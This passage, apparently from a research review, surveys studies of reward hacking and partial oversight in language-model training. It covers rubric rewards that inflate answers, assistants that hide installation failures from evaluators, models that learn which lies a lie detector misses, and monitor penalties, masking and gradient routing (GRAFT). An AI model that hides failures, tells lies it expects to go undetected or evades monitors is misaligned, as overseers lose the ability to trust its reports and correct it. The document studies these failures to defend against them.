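The rubrics help explain this pattern. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to check that a claim is true or that something unwanted is absent carried 8.6%. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is easier to list the facts that a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer could be misleading or tedious.

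The model can always write more, so it has no fixed budget like the robot's ten hours. But each added sentence makes the answer less concise and may add a false claim. As training went on, the answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

With GPT-4o-mini as a weaker judge, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine instead of about 1, and by 1.65 points in science instead of 0.31. Some of the extra drop came from the judge's mistakes. Of the criteria it newly marked as met in medicine, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. A better judge can correct such mistakes, but it still can't reward a quality that no criterion covers.

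Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without consulting a panel. They compare how likely the model is to write its rubric-guided answers when the rubric is in its prompt and when it isn't. With the weak judge, this measure stopped improving around when the panel's rubric scores peaked. With the strong judge, it kept improving to the end, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric. The measure tracks how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it doesn't detect problems with what the rubric omits.

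The evidence is limited because the panel consists of language models, which may share a bias against long answers, and because the researchers trained each version only once. They also didn't test whether giving more weight to truth and brevity would prevent the decline, so the link between the decline and the rubrics' contents is a correlation.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) supports the main finding with criteria written by physicians and held out of training. Across random seeds, model sizes and judges, coverage rose while appropriateness fell below that of the untrained model. The paper attributes much of this loss to adding up scores for separate criteria. If an answer must name a drug, give the dose and warn about an interaction, an additive reward gives two thirds of the credit to an answer that leaves out the warning. Grouping related criteria, so that an answer must meet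 all of them to earn any credit, recovered only a third of the lost appropriateness, and having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each training step on a random part of the rubric, so that the model can't rely on the same criteria every time. This may make the listed criteria harder to exploit, but no part of the rubric will include a quality that the full rubric leaves out.

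Revising the rubric during training could add the missing criteria, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy. *CARE* (2026), unrelated to the method of the same name for buying maths answers, describes two earlier systems that do this. One compares answers from the current model with answers from a reference model and writes new criteria from the differences. The other compares all the current model's answers to the same prompt. If training has made the answers long-winded, comparing them with the reference model's answers could lead to a criterion for brevity. Comparing the current answers only with each other might not, because all of them could be too long. Neither comparison is likely to produce a criterion against a false claim that the model writing the criteria also judges to be true.

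## What happens when oversight detects only some bad behaviour?

An evaluator can miss a behaviour they care about. For example, a user who rates a software assistant from its log may not know that an installation failed if the log has no error message. Unlike a feature that the reward omits, which never affects the score, this failure would have lowered the rating if the user had noticed it. Training can therefore favour an assistant that hides its failures.

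### Rewarding what looks good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an evaluator who compares two attempts at a task after seeing only part of each. In the paper's model, she forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the attempt with the higher expected value under that belief. Ordinary reward learning treats her choices as if she had seen everything. If the same events always produce the same observations, reward learning with unlimited comparisons favours the policy that looks best to her on average.

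In one example, an assistant earns 1 point for installing a driver and can then try to install a second program. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also turn off error messages, but a failure then subtracts 6 because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures. If the second program doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped after the driver or hid a failure.

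The table shows two cases. In case 1, the installation has a 50% chance of success, and an evaluator who sees no mention of it thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In case 2, the chance of success is 10%, and she thinks there is a 90% chance of a hidden failure.

| Assistant's choice | Case 1, true value | Case 1, apparent value | Case 2, true value | Case 2, apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
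| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try, with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1, the best policy is to attempt the task with errors shown, but hiding the errors looks better to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the learned policy looks better than the best policy and also makes the evaluator overestimate its results more.

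In case 2, the best choice is to stop, but the evaluator would probably take the silence for a hidden failure. The assistant therefore attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten, to show that it is not hiding a failure. This is overjustification, which means accepting a worse result so that the evaluator underestimates the policy less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

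They prove that if the best-looking policy isn't truly best, and the truly best policy isn't best-looking, the best-looking policy must show at least one of these two faults relative to the truly best one. More suspicion can help in case 1, where the assistant would show its errors if her suspicion were above 83%. But in case 2, no level of suspicion makes stopping look best, because trying with errors hidden leaves the same log as stopping if the attempt fails and a much better one if it succeeds.

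### Working backwards from beliefs

A developer who knew what the evaluator believed after seeing each log could correct for those beliefs. Suppose an assistant can install a program quietly or skip it, and both leave the same log. The evaluator is 90% sure that the assistant installed the program, and her choices imply that this log is worth 4.5 points more than a known skip, so a quiet installation must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 points more than skipping. This works because the developer can infer the value of skipping from other logs, assuming that an attempt's value is the sum of the values of its steps.

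In the driver example, some ambiguity remains. A successful installation leaves the same log whether error messages were on or off. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, valuing success at 10 in both cases leads to the same choices as valuing it at 0 with messages on and 20 with messages off. A reward model that learned the second pair of values would train the assistant to hide errors, even though it represented the evaluator's beliefs correctly.

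In general, let G list the true value of every possible sequence of events, and let B be the matrix that averages those values according to the evaluator's beliefs. Her choices reveal only BG, up to a constant. If a different set of step rewards would change G by a nonzero G′ with BG′ = 0, no number of comparisons can detect the change. The true values can be identified, up to a constant, only if no such G′ exists.

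Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which ordinary reward learning chose the wrong action. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the right action in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because the feedback was still ambiguous. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

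The harder problem is finding out what evaluators believe. Beliefs differ between people, and nobody pictures the complete state of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes describing a belief more simply, as a list of how strongly the evaluator thinks each of several features was present. This work is still theoretical.

### Lie detectors that help label preferences

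Another approach is to warn evaluators when a response may be false. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this on about 65,000 pairs of responses, each with one truthful response and one that contradicted facts in the prompt. They used 5% of the pairs to train a lie detector, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. In the experiment, cheap labellers prefer a lie if the detector misses it, but flagged responses go to an expensive labeller who recognises the lie.

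They simulated the labellers with fixed rewards:

- an undetected lie earns 2
- a truthful response earns 1
- a detected lie earns −1

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected one about 12% of the time (the paper gives 5% for the second figure). If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without knowing which lies will pass earns an average of

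2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Indiscriminate lying earns less on average than the 1 point for honesty whenever the hit rate t is above one third. At a hit rate of 70%, it earns an average of −0.1 points, so a model that still gains from lying must have learned which lies tend to go undetected.

With GRPO, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lied in more than 85% of its responses when the hit rate was below about 70%. One model trained with a 57% hit rate lied 93% of the time, while one trained with a 95% hit rate lied 8% of the time. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the hit rate fell but stayed below 25% at realistic hit rates. The original model lied in 22% of its responses, so DPO mostly avoided increasing lying.

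GRPO probably did worse because it lets the model explore, whereas DPO learns from fixed pairs of responses that the model didn't write. GRPO also depends on a reward model that has to learn which lies go undetected, and a high hit rate leaves few examples of these in the labels. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model more precise training data, the policy needed a higher hit rate to stay honest. A better reward model can therefore make the outcome worse if the labels reward undetected lies.

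GRPO also penalises the policy for moving its probabilities away from the starting model's, and the weight on this penalty, β, affected how often the model lied. At a hit rate of about 70%, around 90% of responses were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as β increased. At a hit rate of about 90%, β made much less difference, and with DPO it made no clear difference. A strong penalty helps only if the starting model is honest, and it also limits what the model can learn.

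Cundy and Gleave recommend a hit rate above 90%, a method with little exploration, a strong penalty and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling. They got one false alarm per 100 truthful responses at a 91% hit rate, and more than ten at a rate above 99%. False alarms matter more if developers save money by treating every flag as a proven lie. In preliminary tests of that version, lying became more common again at hit rates above 90%, perhaps because the labels then also led to penalties for some truthful responses.

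These thresholds may not hold elsewhere. The experiment used one dataset and simulated labellers, and the detector was trained and tested on similar examples. A larger model's internal activations could be easier to read, but the model could also learn from fewer undetected lies.

### Penalise, drop or route

In reinforcement learning, a developer can use a monitor's flag in at least three ways. They can subtract a penalty from the flagged response's reward, or drop the response from training (masking). They can also use gradient routing, which leaves the reward unchanged but lets the response update only a set of parameters that the developer later deletes.

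Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question: two honest successes, three failures, two flagged cheats and one cheat that the monitor misses. Successes and cheats get a reward of 1, and failures get 0. The table shows each response's reward minus the group mean, with a penalty of 2 for a flag. In the last two rows, the mean covers only unflagged responses.

| Use of the flag | Honest success | Failure | Flagged cheat | Missed cheat |
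|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.375 | −0.625 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| Penalise | +0.875 | −0.125 | −1.125 | +0.875 |
| Drop | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Route | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5, removable parameters only | +0.5 |

The missed cheat always gets the same push as an honest success, and the penalty more than doubles that push. Dropping and routing look identical in this one group for the parameters the developer keeps. Any advantage of routing must come from its effect on later responses or on how much each missed cheat changes the kept parameters.

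*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares the first two options, using probes (classifiers that read the model's activations) and language-model judges as monitors. Larger penalties relative to the rest of the reward correlated with less reward hacking (correlation −0.65). But if the penalty dominates the reward, the model may mainly learn to evade the monitor. Dropping responses flagged by the probe kept the activations from drifting in a way that would undermine it, but some reward hacking still went undetected. Dropping had no benefit with the judges.

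### Routing in a small gridworld

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) tested the third option on a 5 × 5 grid with two goal squares, a diamond and a ghost. The agent should go to the diamond, and an episode ends when it reaches either square. Each square has a fixed chance of being under oversight. If the agent finishes on a square without oversight, the training process receives no information about whether it was the diamond or the ghost. The agent sees which squares are under oversight, so it can behave differently when oversight is absent.

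With 10% oversight, neither square is under oversight in 81% of episodes. Cloud and colleagues compared three ways of training on such data:

- Naive training gives −1 for a ghost under oversight and +1 for any other goal square. The agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to go to nearby ghosts otherwise.
- Dropping every episode without a label never produced a good policy, however long training lasted. Dropping as many episodes regardless of oversight eventually worked, so the shortage of data wasn't the main problem. The agent had no training for situations without oversight.
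- Routing used a network with a diamond module and a ghost module. A labelled episode updated only the matching module, and an unlabelled one could update both. After training, the researchers steered the agent with the diamond module alone.

In one example, the steered agent, trained with 10% oversight, headed for the diamond even though neither square was under oversight. With 5% oversight, routing performed about as well as the other methods did with six times as much.

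Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption. Once labelled cases have created a feature in one module, that module also helps on similar unlabelled cases, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the feature. They saw a related effect in a language model. When they routed training on the word "California" to a single internal dimension, words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with it. But the grid is tiny, the results depend on what the developer routes and where, and the remaining module must be able to act sensibly on its own.

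### GRAFT

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, extend the method to larger language models and call it GRAFT. GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons to each layer, one of which the developer deletes after training. Responses that the monitor doesn't flag update both sets. Flagged responses update only the set that will be deleted, at double strength. Without the doubling, flagged responses would have a weaker total effect, which would act as a hidden penalty.

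The main test trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in code. The reward had loopholes that allowed three kinds of misconduct, and the monitor caught every case of one kind and none of the others. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on data that made misconduct more likely. The table shows the share of responses with any misconduct.

| Training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
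| Penalty for flagged responses | about 26% |
| Both sets of neurons, no routing, one set deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

With the penalty, the misconduct that the monitor could catch disappeared, so the remaining 26% was all undetected. A developer relying on the monitor might conclude that the model was free of misconduct. When Ward and colleagues chose among the models other than GRAFT using only the results such a developer would see, they selected a penalised model with misconduct in 28% of its responses. As with a one-sided check, a developer could not detect the problem from the training record alone.

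GRAFT also raised the share of puzzles solved honestly by roughly 16 percentage points, about as much as the best alternatives. Before deletion, the model showed the detectable kind of misconduct in up to 38% of its responses. The other kinds never spread, perhaps because the model was already earning the reward through detectable misconduct and had little to gain from them.

That explanation doesn't cover every experiment. In some smaller tests, undetected cheating continued throughout training but mostly disappeared after the removable neurons were deleted. Absorption could explain this, although Ward and colleagues call their evidence for it weak. Alternatively, the removable neurons may already have made the undetected cheats likely, so each one caused only a small update to the rest of the model.

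### What the separate environment contributed

Both sets of neurons are active during the main training, so it never trains the kept set alone, which is the form the developer will deploy. GRAFT therefore also trains the kept set alone in a second environment that offers no opportunity for misconduct, which the paper calls an anchor environment. In the 8-billion-parameter test, the anchor environment consisted of ordinary programming problems and supplied 64 responses for every 1,024 from the puzzles.

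A developer who already had a clean environment that taught the right skill might not need GRAFT. Here, training on the programming problems alone led to no misconduct but improved puzzle-solving only slightly. The table's 22% for training without routing suggests that neither the second environment nor the deletion was enough.

The second environment was not essential in this test. The model trained without it had a task score of 77.8 and showed misconduct in 0.4% of responses, compared with 79.2 and 1.6% for the model trained with it, and Ward and colleagues report no significant difference. The second environment mattered more in six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, where it was the same task with a penalty for flagged responses. Without it, task performance fell almost to zero in two tasks and below the starting model's in a third.

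Of the three uses of a flag compared on the toy tasks, penalising and dropping nearly eliminated detectable misconduct but left high rates of the undetectable kind. GRAFT had the least misconduct overall, although penalties often gave better task performance, possibly because some useful skills were stored in the deleted neurons. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model almost always chose misconduct during training, so GRAFT had no honest successes to learn from, and the penalty did slightly better on the task.

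In a further experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained misconduct, and flagged a random 20% of the bad sessions. When a prompt told the model to cheat, the GRAFT model did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained with every bad session removed. Without that prompt, GRAFT without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT, and most methods had misconduct on fewer than 5% of tasks, though the rate was higher when only the flagged sessions were removed. Each method had a single training run, so small differences mean little.

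### Designed and real blind spots

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which a penalty fails, so their results show that routing can succeed where a penalty doesn't, but not how often developers face such cases. When only half of the arithmetic puzzles allowed misconduct, a simpler method called inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT. With this method, developers tell the model during training that misconduct is acceptable or expected, then remove that instruction afterwards.

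The monitor's blind spots in the main test were also unusually clear-cut, since it caught all of one kind of misconduct and none of the others. The detectable kind was the most common at the start. This may be realistic, because developers tend to build monitors for problems they have already seen, but it also favours GRAFT, which needs plenty of flagged cases to fill the removable neurons. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable forms in three toy tasks, GRAFT still mostly worked in two, but in the third the final model misbehaved about 60% of the time.

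Misses seem easier to handle when they are random. In the toy tasks, routing led to less misconduct than the penalty did, even when the monitor flagged only one in ten detectable cases. The 32-billion-parameter experiment also used random flags. Real monitors are more likely to miss subtle or unfamiliar cases, which may have little in common with the flagged ones. If so, what the removable neurons learn from flagged cases may not generalize to the missed ones.

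Cundy and Gleave's lie detector has more realistic blind spots, because they came from training a real classifier and weren't chosen by the researchers. But Cundy and Gleave didn't test routing. GRAFT's reinforcement-learning experiments used simple rules as monitors, so it is still unknown how routing works with a language-model judge. A more realistic test would be to train a model with such a judge, then audit a random sample of the responses the judge passed.
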